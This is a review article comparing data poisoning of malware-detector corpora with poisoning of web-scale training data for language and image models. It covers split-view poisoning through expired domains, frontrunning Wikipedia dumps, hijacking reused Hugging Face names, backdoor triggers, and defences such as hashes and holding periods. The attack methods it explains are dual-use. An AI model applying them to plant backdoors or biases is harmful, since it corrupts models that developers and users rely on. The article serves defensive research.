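# Data Poisoning of Malware Corpora and of Foundation Model Training Data: Which Defences Carry Over

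## How malware corpora and web training datasets are built, and what poisoning them means

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves as an attacker wants. Researchers first demonstrated it in computer security. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the earliest cases targeted the automatic writing of signatures for computer worms (2006) and a spam filter (2008), and demonstrations against malware detectors followed. Poisoning is now also a concern for foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers train these large models once on very broad data and then adapt them to many uses.

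Developers of malware detectors and of language models both need more training examples than people can inspect, and both get them from strangers. Antivirus companies train detectors on malware corpora, which are collections of malicious and harmless files that anyone, including attackers, can contribute to. Language model developers train on web pages that outsiders can edit, comment on or buy. Antivirus companies have dealt with hostile contributors for longer, so their controls are an obvious place to look for defences. Whether a control still works on web text depends on how each kind of corpus is built.

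### From an uploaded file to a malware detector

Antivirus products combine signatures, which match known threats, with classifiers that learn from examples. Many of these classifiers read a file without running it and decide whether it is malicious before the user opens it. They need examples of both malware and goodware (harmless software). According to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), training takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Goodware is the harder class to cover because ordinary software exists in so many versions, custom builds and compiler outputs. Companies therefore often use feeds of user-submitted files, sometimes adding a small vetted collection of their own.

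Many of those files pass through a multi-scanner service, a site that runs an uploaded file through many antivirus engines and shares the results. The best known is VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can submit a file from a browser or by script, and the service uses over 70 scanners and blocklists. It shares the results with the submitter and with partner companies, which use them to improve their own systems. Paying customers may also get the file itself.

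*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) documents each step in building a public research dataset of 3.2 million files. Suppose somebody uploads a Windows program in January 2024 that nobody has uploaded before. Within 24 hours, the team retrieves the service's report, which shows whether each of about 70 engines flagged the program as malicious and, if so, under what name. The team fetches the report again at least 90 days after the upload, because verdicts change as engines catch up with new threats. If the program still looks harmless, the team makes sure that the engines have rescanned it at least 30 days after it first appeared.

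The team then labels each file from its latest verdicts. A file counts as benign if no engine flags it, and as malicious if five or more products flag it, provided the products have no known relationship, such as one company licensing another's engine. The team discards files that fit neither label, drops near-duplicates of files it has already picked that week, and draws a fixed number from the rest, half malicious and half benign.

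A threshold of five is a convention, and other teams choose differently. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, points out that a report might show 34 detections from 72 engines but the service gives no overall label. It recommends a threshold of four, based on the team's earlier work training a classifier on data labelled at several thresholds. *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of such rules changed noticeably over four months of 2019, especially for recent apps, which is a reason to distrust any fixed number.

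Next, software turns the program into a row of numbers, its features. The EMBER format uses 2,568 of them, including measures of file size, byte frequencies, suspicious strings, header fields and the digital signature. The learning algorithm receives only this row and the label. It adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the vendor ships the trained classifier to customers' machines.

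How closely commercial products follow this route is less certain than the research literature can make it seem. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on this chain that does not assume antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions. The attack targets detectors further down the line, whose builders treat the engines' consensus as the correct label.

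### From a web page to a language model

Web pages enter a dataset through a crawl, in which a program visits addresses and copies what it finds, so nobody has to upload them. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes such copies, and many developers start from them. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a recent release of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all fetched within two weeks.

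A curation pipeline is the series of automatic steps that turns crawled web pages into training text. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these steps for an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. An extraction program first removes menus and code from each page, leaving the readable text. Rule filters then reject pages whose addresses are on a blocklist for spam and adult content, and pages whose text is too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols, or contains common spam phrases. A small classifier checks that the text is in English. These filters cut 252.6 billion documents, from 104 Common Crawl releases, to 38.8 billion.

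The developers next removed duplicates. Exact copies alone made up 67% of what was left. They kept only the most recently crawled version of near-copies and cut long passages that recur across pages, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Two more classifiers assign the bicycle page to one of 24 topics and give it a quality score. The developers had trained the quality classifier to prefer text resembling question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations over ordinary web text. Finally, they sampled a mixture that favours high scores and certain topics, including science and software.

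The training mix included about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the starting number. A given page's chance of inclusion was higher than one in eighty, because the starting number counts a page again each time a crawl revisited it. Web text supplied about three quarters of the mix's 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The rest came from academic PDFs, program code, mathematical pages and a very small amount of Wikipedia text. Apart from the blocklist of addresses, no step in the web pipeline takes into account who wrote a page or why.

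Pretraining is the first training run on this mixture. The model reads a stretch of text, predicts the next token, and changes slightly when the prediction is wrong, trillions of times. Fine-tuning then uses much smaller, selected data, such as example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with a score. It turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. The source of risk also changes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied how practical this is much less than how practical it is to tamper with the web.

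### Lists of addresses and stored copies

Web datasets are distributed either as lists of addresses or as stored copies, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this difference. LAION-5B, a dataset for models that connect pictures with words, is a list of five billion image addresses, each with a caption. It leaves out the images because storing them would take several hundred terabytes and raise questions of copyright and privacy, so everyone who trains on LAION downloads them from the original sites. Wikipedia's dumps and Common Crawl's releases are snapshots, which are dated copies that a curator stores and distributes whole.

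If a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, its content can change after publication, for example because a domain name has expired and someone else has bought it. A snapshot avoids this problem, but it preserves whatever was on the page when it was copied, including a malicious edit that volunteers undid minutes later. Snapshots can stay in use for years. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3, a 2025 model, dates from March 2023.

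Malware researchers combine publishing data with pointing to it. Joyce and colleagues could not release the original files, so they published features, labels and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes. A researcher with access to VirusTotal can look up a hash and download the file. Like a list of web addresses, the hashes point to content that somebody else holds, but each hash identifies one exact sequence of bytes, whereas the content at a web address can change.

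### What an attacker wants and what an attacker controls

Some attackers aim to make a model worse overall, which NIST classes as an attack on availability. Lan and colleagues trained malware detectors on a dataset of 40,000 Android apps and found that poisoning 1% of the training set cut performance by 15% at the low false-alarm rates a usable product needs. Language models are a less attractive target for this kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that large neural networks tolerate a great deal of random noise and that noisy data can even help them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists degrading a future model among an attacker's possible aims, but one of its examples is the narrower case of a model that answers certain phrases with nonsense.

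A targeted attack makes the model produce one chosen mistake without affecting its general performance. In the Android experiments, poison amounting to 0.015% of the training data was enough to make a detector flag a particular harmless app as malware, which could ruin a competitor's product. In a comparable attack on text models, Graf and colleagues pretrained small language models on web data containing a tiny share of passages that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models then assigned higher probability to completions favouring that company. Later fine-tuning on clean data weakened the preference.

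The remaining aim is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Severi and colleagues placed a pattern in harmless programs so that a detector would learn to associate it with harmless software. Malware carrying the same pattern could then evade detection. Souly and colleagues trained language models that wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produced gibberish. Just 250 poisoned documents planted this backdoor in every model size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters. NIST observes that a backdoor requires the attacker to have control both during training and when the model is used. A malware author already has control at the second stage because he writes the file that the detector examines. Someone attacking a chatbot must either type the trigger himself or get it into text that other people feed to the model.

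An attacker's options also depend on which parts of a training example they can control. Content is the easiest, because anyone can upload a file to a multi-scanner service or comment on many web pages they don't own.

Labels are harder for an attacker to control in malware corpora because antivirus engines assign them. Severi and colleagues considered direct control impossible, so they studied clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters examples whose labels remain correct. Lan and colleagues showed that an attacker can control labels indirectly, through label spoofing. They added to harmless apps a fragment that antivirus engines recognise from real malware, and on average 20 engines then flagged each app, although it still did nothing harmful. In LAION, the caption serves as the label and is fixed in the published list, so a new owner of an image's address can replace the image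 but not its caption. Plain text has no separate labels. In pretraining, the correct answer is the next word on the page, so whoever writes the page also determines the correct answers.

Third, an attacker can exploit timing. An uploader chooses when a file first appears, and antivirus engines may misjudge it for a while. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that enough engines flagged a month or more later to earn a malicious label. A corpus built from first-day verdicts would have labelled them benign. On the web, an attacker can edit a Wikipedia article just before the scheduled copy reaches it.

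### The two kinds of corpus compared

| | Malware corpus | Web training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the examples | Malware authors and ordinary software makers | Mostly ordinary writers, with an unknown number of manipulators |
| Who labels them | About 70 antivirus engines, through a threshold that the corpus builder picks | Nobody, for plain text; the source page supplies captions for images |
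| Who stores the bytes | The multi-scanner service; research datasets may circulate as hashes | The curator, for snapshots; nobody, for lists of addresses |
| How often developers rebuild the model | Regularly, if it is to keep up with new malware | Seldom from scratch; fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat |
| How an error shows | A missed infection, or a false alarm on a program that others can check | A slanted or false answer, often with no reference to check it against |

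Malicious files are the work of adversaries by definition, and a malware corpus needs them. They make up half of the EMBER2024 training set. A vendor therefore gains little from learning that a file's author meant harm, and should worry instead about wrong labels or strange regularities among the harmless files. Most web text is not written by adversaries, and a developer of language models should exclude any page written to manipulate the model. With billions of other pages to choose from, the developer loses almost nothing by dropping one, but such pages are hard to recognise.

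How often a model is rebuilt also affects how long poison lasts. Joyce and colleagues note that detectors lose accuracy on malware newer than their training data, so a vendor has reason to retrain on fresh files even when nobody suspects an attack. Each retraining is a chance to leave out bad examples. Pretraining gives far fewer such chances. Developing the base model took over 90% of the computing used for *Olmo 3*, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison at this stage may require retraining from scratch.

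In both fields, the damage from poisoning may not be visible early. Lan and colleagues expect a general loss of accuracy to become noticeable only once the malware detector is in use, and standard tests of a language model can miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. But a detector's false alarm concerns one identifiable file, and anyone can use VirusTotal to compare dozens of engines' verdicts on it. There is no comparable way to check a chatbot's mild preference for one aircraft maker, and the user may assume that it came from legitimate training data.

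## Checking that downloaded content is what was first collected

Before looking for poison in a dataset, a developer can do a simpler check of whether the downloaded content matches what was first collected. For a dataset published as a list of web addresses, it often doesn't, usually for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could hide malicious changes among the innocent ones. They called the method split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and a later downloader see different content at the same address.

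### Why an address does not fix content

LAION's maintainers downloaded each image once, while building their list of image URLs. A developer who visits the same URL a year later gets whatever the server returns that day, and the list doesn't describe the original image precisely enough to reveal whether it has been replaced.

Servers change hands because domain names are leased, and anyone can register a name once its lease lapses. The new holder then controls every address under that name, including those in datasets published years earlier. He does not have to break into a website or know when people will download the data, because every later download comes from his server. People already buy expired domains to exploit the trust attached to them. Carlini and colleagues point to buyers who took over the names of defunct banks, and others who acquired names from which websites were still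 loading program code.

### How much of the data was for sale

To measure the vulnerability, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if the name did not exist in any of the four lookups. An expired domain counted as buyable if at least one registrar was offering it that August. The team left out names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from squatters is slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset an attacker could control with a given budget.

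| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
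| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). The team chose 0.01% because earlier experiments had poisoned image-and-text models with that share of the training data.

Older lists generally have more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the list, so some of the domains they collected early had expired before they published it.

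### Whether anyone would have downloaded the poison

Buying a domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people are still downloading it. To see whether they were, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests to them for twelve months from August 2022. The team answered every image request with a "not found" error, so it poisoned nobody's data.

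About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of which had nothing to do with datasets. The team counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for a dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains, and if at least half of that address's requests were for the dataset's images. This rule misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines, but the team still counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In the paper, this total covers six months of tracking, although the server ran for twelve, so the yearly rate is uncertain. The billion-image lists were downloaded in full less often than smaller ones because people mostly use subsets of them.

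The download program img2dataset accounted for roughly three quarters of the traffic, so a defender could reach most of the people at risk by changing that one program.

### What a thousand replaced images could do

The buyer of a domain cannot edit LAION's captions, so an attacker has to use existing ones. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model label an unrelated photograph as an apple, for instance, they took 1,000 entries on buyable domains whose captions mentioned apples and replaced all 1,000 pictures with the photograph. They did this for ten different labels, then trained a standard image-and-text model on the altered dataset. For 60% of the targets, the model gave the chosen photograph the false label.

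In a second test, they took captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe and paired them with harmless pictures. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses this type of model in its safety filter to block explicit images. With the poisoned model, the filter misclassified 90% of the targeted pictures.

The attack used 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, about a fortieth of what $60 would buy. The simulation allowed a budget of up to $1,000 because the attacker needs images with suitable captions. The success rates are rough, since they come from one training run with ten targets for each test. The attack changed how the model treated one chosen picture at a time, a much narrower aim than damaging the whole model.

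### The search for past attacks

Because the vulnerability had existed for years, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, the original pictures were available for comparison. Among domains hosting more than ten images, one fitted the pattern. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files turned up two more candidates, but in both cases the owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the site had only re-encoded its images.

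LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had saved the original files. The team had only embeddings, rows of numbers that summarise what a picture shows. Five months after the dataset's release, the embeddings of 175 million images differed measurably from the originals. These images were spread across 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found none that looked malicious.

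Finding no attack in two datasets up to 2022 is mildly reassuring, but it cannot rule out a small, careful attack on a domain outside the sample. Such an attack would be hard to spot among the many harmless changes.

### Checking hashes, and what it costs

Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash of every image alongside its address and caption. The maintainer computes the hash when first downloading the image. Anyone who later downloads an image from the same address computes its hash and keeps the image only if the two hashes match. With a strong hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a domain's new owner cannot pass off a replacement.

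The check is exact, so it also rejects harmless changes. If a website recompresses an image, crops it or uploads a sharper version, the bytes change and the hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M by comparing the files from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Dead links had removed about 12% of the dataset, and hash checking would remove a further 55%, leaving a third.

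In 2022, about 1% of the dataset, or some 34,000 images, sat on expired domains. Even if an attacker had bought every one of those domains, discarding 1.8 million images to guard against replacement would remove roughly fifty for each one at risk.

Downloading soon after release should reduce the loss, but perhaps not by much, given how many LAION-400M images had changed within five months. Some of those images may only appear changed because they were processed differently. Dead links add to the loss whether or not anyone checks hashes. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links used in its experiments were dead. DataComp-1B was released in 2023 with 1.39 billion links, of which *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) counts 1.12 billion still working the following year. Each research group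 therefore ends up with a different version of the same dataset, as *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) observes.

A perceptual hash summarises a picture's appearance and barely changes when the picture is resized or recompressed, so checking it would let harmless changes through. COYO-700M came with such hashes. They would catch a careless replacement such as the squatter's advertisement, which the team found by comparing appearance. But other researchers have shown how to adjust a picture until its perceptual hash matches a chosen value, and the tolerance for harmless changes makes this easier. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

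### Who adopted hashes, and who checks them

Before this work, two of the ten datasets, the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub, had cryptographic hashes. Neither had an official downloader. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial downloaders for each dataset, and in both cases only one could verify the hashes.

After the team contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to img2dataset that checks images against the published hashes. According to the program's PyPI documentation, it hashes each image as it arrives but makes this check only if the user turns the option on. The documentation recommends the option for users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

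LAION (2024) gives a slightly different account of its hashes. When it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned list of 5.5 billion links, it said that it had computed MD5 hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. MD5 is an older and weaker function, but the practical attacks on it require the attacker to make both files, and the buyer of an expired domain did not make the original picture. *Trainwreck* (2023), a study of attacks on image classifiers, therefore overstates the danger from expired domains when it warns that padding a poisoned file until its MD5 matches the original's may be easy. The weakness would help an attacker who planted the innocent picture himself before the dataset was built.

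A hash protects content only against changes made after somebody computes it. LAION-5B draws on web copies up to September 2022, and LAION computed the hashes months later. If a picture had already changed and whoever computed its hash had no earlier copy, the hash matches the changed version. *Trainwreck* calls hashing a reliable defence if the defender has a canonical copy that is guaranteed clean.

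*DataComp* (2023) describes a better order of work, in which the images are downloaded and hashed before the list is published. The team downloaded the images while building CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image and caption pairs, and included a SHA-256 hash for each in the published table, with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the dataset, notes that because the images were not released, anyone who wants to use the dataset must collect them from the web again.

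Carlini and colleagues list three other web datasets that came out without hashes after their paper first circulated. When they submitted the paper to the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no flaw in established defences. The team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. They partly explained the slow uptake by saying that LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

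### Why malware corpora do not pay the same price

Malware researchers fetch listed files from a multi-scanner service by hash, and they can check the hash with almost no effort. The service returns the bytes it stored at upload, regardless of what has since happened to the website that offered the program. If a malware author changes the program, the new version gets its own entry and the old file stays unchanged.

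The full control consists of a hash and an archived copy of each file. A developer training on web images who has only the hashes can detect that an image has changed but can't recover the original, and so has to discard it. Using hashes alone still protects against altered files, but it loses data that antivirus companies keep because they store their samples.

Security researchers also keep copies of web content. *Open Dataset of Phishing and Tor Hidden Services Screen-captures* (2019) describes about 460 screenshots of phishing pages and 37,500 of sites on the anonymous Tor network. Both collections contain the images themselves, with three kinds of hash for each image. If they had contained only the sites' addresses, later users would have had to capture whatever pages remained there.

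A hash fixes a file's content but not its label. Suppose one team lists a program that no antivirus engine flagged and trains on it as goodware. Three months later, a second team uses the hash to fetch exactly the same bytes, but eight engines now flag the program, so the team trains on it as malware. Publishing labels with the hashes, as Joyce and colleagues did, lets a later team knowingly reuse the original labels. LAION has the opposite problem, because its captions are fixed but its pictures can change.

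The protection also disappears when a security dataset lists something other than files. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) uses 1.52 million domain names that VirusTotal first saw between January and May 2026 and that at least five of its engines flagged. Domain names have the same weakness here as in LAION, because the site behind one can change hands or be cleaned up. A researcher who visits later may find nothing malicious.

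### Datasets that store their content

If the archive provides most of the protection, the obvious remedy for image datasets is to distribute the images themselves. Carlini and colleagues considered this the simplest defence but thought it unrealistic for most web data. Storage may be the smallest obstacle. According to the img2dataset documentation, downloading all 5.8 billion LAION images, shrunk to a size suitable for training, took seven days on ten machines and filled 240 terabytes. A large laboratory can store that much, but copyright and privacy limit its freedom to share the collection.

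Two datasets avoid the copyright problem by using images with permissive terms. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset of public-domain images, archived partly because other people can change what an open web link leads to. Its makers replace any image that has to be removed with a similar one from about 25 million others in their collection, which keeps the dataset's size and character stable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proposes CommonCatalog, a collection of Creative Commons images, partly because its makers can lawfully store and share them. It includes dead links and poisoning among the problems with LAION's lists. Both collections are far smaller than LAION, so a developer who wants billions of images still has to rely on links.

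Lists of links are still used for smaller datasets too. *Theia* (2026) reconstructs part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs whose public release contains only labels and addresses. Its downloading program checks for incomplete files and error pages disguised as pictures. Whenever a link fails, the program tries another from the remaining 1.7 million, until it has 100,000 intact images. These checks cannot detect an intact picture that differs from the one originally labelled, which a domain's new owner could easily supply.

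Split-view poisoning affects only people who download after an attacker has taken over a domain on the public list. A laboratory that downloaded LAION in 2022 and kept the files can train on them for years without exposure to domains bought later, and it can hash its copy to detect tampering in storage.

Language models are less exposed to this attack because their training text usually comes as stored content, and stored files are easy to check. In *File checksums*, a discussion of Dolma, a large text dataset hosted on Hugging Face, jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes because a download of so many files is hard to verify. A Hugging Face staff member replied that the site's storage already names each file by its SHA-256 hash, so users can compare that name with the hash of the file they downloaded. The files are not re-encoded during download, so every unaltered file will match.

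Hash checks verify only that content did not change between the dataset's maker and its user. If a web page was already malicious when the crawler copied it, its text will still have a valid hash. Somebody who buys a lapsed domain before a crawl can therefore still get text into the next snapshot, and defending against that requires judging whether the source is trustworthy.

Checking hashes also depends on the honesty of whoever publishes them. Carlini and colleagues assume that maintainers are trustworthy and give everyone the same list. To remove that assumption, they suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, modelled on the logs that record websites' security certificates. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could not then give one customer a different list without leaving evidence.

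### Names that change hands on model and dataset hubs

Stored datasets can still change if a developer fetches them by name. Hugging Face identifies each model or dataset by its owner's account name followed by its own name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the account name, create a model with the old model's name, and receive every request still made for the original.

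If the owner deleted the account, users notice their programs failing before the impostor arrives. The takeover is harder to notice if the model was transferred to a new owner, for example because one company bought another. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name, so programs keep working even after the old account is gone. Once a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's version without any interruption.

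Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose original owners had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing hidden code, and gained access to the machines each service used to run them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. As of September 2025, the researchers still considered the underlying risk unsolved.

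They demonstrated the attack on models and did not test datasets. Datasets are named the same way, so the attack is plausible for them too, and the consequences for training could be worse than with expired domains. Someone who buys an expired domain replaces a small share of the images in a list and cannot change the captions, while someone who takes over a dataset's name supplies every example and label.

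It is less clear how often an attacker gets a usable opportunity. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined a related flaw in the small applications hosted on Hugging Face. An application's web address joins the owner's name and the application's name with a hyphen, so if either name contains a hyphen, several combinations can produce the same address. Of 938,602 applications, 438,967 had at least one unregistered alternative owner name, which an attacker could use if the application were deleted. A search found nine websites that still embedded a deleted application with such an address. The study gives this as a lower bound, but it is far below the number of theoretically vulnerable names.

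Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers request a particular revision of a model as well as its name, much as malware researchers request files. Hugging Face keeps its repositories in the version-control system Git, which derives a revision's identifier from its contents, so a new owner who uploads different files cannot reproduce the old identifier. A request for the old revision then fails, whereas a request by name alone would fetch the new owner's files. If the original owner has deleted everything, the failed request leaves the developer without data, so the researchers also advise keeping a scanned copy in storage that the developer controls.

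## Choosing when to take content and how long to hold it

Hashes don't protect against a malicious edit that was already on a page when the curator copied it. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could arrange this by editing a page just before the scheduled copy. They called it frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker gets ahead of the volunteers who would undo the edit. Curators can counter this by copying at unpredictable times, or by holding the copy until reviewers have had time to check the edits. Malware researchers also hold files back, sometimes for months, before deciding that they are harmless.

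### How the copying order gave attackers a schedule

Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live site and offers regular dumps instead, so developers train on the dumps. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, an open text dataset. Some developers repeat Wikipedia text several times in the training mix, so their models would train on a poisoned article more than once. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, suggests that developers do this.

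Vandalism is common on the live site, but volunteers often undo it within minutes. A malicious edit made at a random time is therefore unlikely to be there when the dump program reaches the page.

When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia's dumps in 2022, a new dump began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of ID number, at a pace that barely changed from one dump to the next. Wikimedia also published live progress reports, so anyone could see when a dump had started. If a program copied an article six hours into one dump, it would probably copy it about six hours into the next.

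The team tested such predictions against Wikipedia's public edit history. Every edit has a time stamp, so the last edit to an article that a dump includes and the first it leaves out show roughly when the program copied that article. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the copy time the team inferred from these edits.

### How many articles an attacker could have reached

The team studied past edits to Wikipedia because vandalising it themselves would have harmed the people who maintain it. They collected every English Wikipedia edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the stock phrases editors leave in their comments. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which makes some vandalism look shorter-lived than it was. Even so, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

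The attack fails if the attacker edits an article after the program has copied it, or so early that a volunteer undoes the edit before the program copies it. Using cautious assumptions about both risks, the team calculated that one attempt per article would have put malicious edits to at least 6.5% of English articles into the dump.

Carlini and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offending addresses. They also chose the best moment for each edit in hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could keep restoring an edit to a few chosen pages. The 6.5% is best read as an average chance of success. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles, the number of documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoor, would take about 3,800 edits, which rate limits and bans would seriously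 hinder.

The team repeated the analysis on 35 non-English Wikipedias and found 22 of them more exposed than the English one. The estimated share of exposed articles ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their timing is easier to predict. A few very small ones, such as Slovak and Slovenian, got very low estimates, mainly because they have too few edits to show precisely when each page was copied. Exposure matters more for other languages than for English, because multilingual datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

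### Random order and a holding period

Both defences that Carlini and colleagues propose lengthen the time an attacker must keep a malicious edit in place. The attack usually fails if that time is longer than volunteers need to notice the edit.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would know the day an article would be copied but not the hour. Volunteers on English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If a malicious edit were live for 2.5 of the 24 hours, the copy would miss about 90% of such edits (1 − 2.5/24). This assumes that the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the edits each time they are removed.

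The unprotected tenth is larger than the 6.5% that the team estimated for the existing system, but the 6.5% is a minimum, based on the least favourable timing for an attacker that the data allowed. Volunteers undo only about half of vandalism within five minutes, so an attacker who could predict the copying time to within five minutes might succeed on about half of all articles. Better prediction would not help the attacker if articles were copied in a random order.

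The other defence is a holding period. Wikimedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during that day, and then release it. Suppose someone inserts a false claim at 14:00, the program copies the page at 14:02, and a moderator removes the claim at 14:20. The existing system would keep the claim in that dump permanently, but with a holding period the published copy would include the correction. Corrections must come from trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the holding period to delete good text or reverse a genuine correction.

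Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the holding period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the dump. The remaining 10% consists of edits that nobody notices for a day. Random ordering over 24 hours misses much the same edits, so combining the two would do little to catch them. Holding edits for more than a day could still catch some.

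### Edits that outlast the wait

Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to turn to quiet articles and to languages with few moderators, where volunteers are slow to correct edits and a one-day hold may be too short. Some edits would survive any holding period because they look legitimate. A series of small changes could shift what a model learns even if a human reviewer would accept each one. The passages Graf and colleagues used to favour one aircraft maker over another had a similar effect, creating a slight preference with no obvious falsehood to remove.

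Wikimedia's data show how slowly the last corrections arrive. To decide how far back a daily job should look when it marks edits as reverted, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million edits across all Wikimedia sites that somebody later undid by restoring an earlier version of the page. At the time, the job looked back 48 hours.

| Time before somebody undid the edit | Share of undone edits | Running total |
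|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| 48 hours to 7 days | 6.6% | 61.7% |
| 7 to 30 days | 8.4% | 70.1% |
| 30 to 90 days | 6.9% | 77.1% |
| 90 days to a year | 9.5% | 86.6% |
| Over a year | 13.4% | 100% |

These figures are much less encouraging than 90% in a day, but they also cover good-faith edits, changes by automated programs, and every Wikimedia project, not only Wikipedia. The 30 sites with the most delayed reversions are all Wiktionaries, the foundation's dictionaries, where at least 96% of reversions came in a later calendar month than the edit. Bulk clean-ups of automated entries are a likelier explanation than overlooked vandalism. The count also leaves out bad edits that nobody has yet undone, so it doesn't measure the true survival rate of an attack. It does suggest that the benefit of waiting longer drops quickly after the first two days, though a small benefit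 continues for years.

### What Wikimedia has changed since the disclosure

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before Carlini and colleagues published. The foundation has since rebuilt much of its dump system, but apparently for other reasons. On 12 January 2026 it decided to publish new exports alongside the old dumps and to produce both once a month instead of twice, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. In another entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the engineers explain that they wanted to guarantee a level of service and switch off the old system. Neither entry gives poisoning as a reason or proposes a random order or a holding period.

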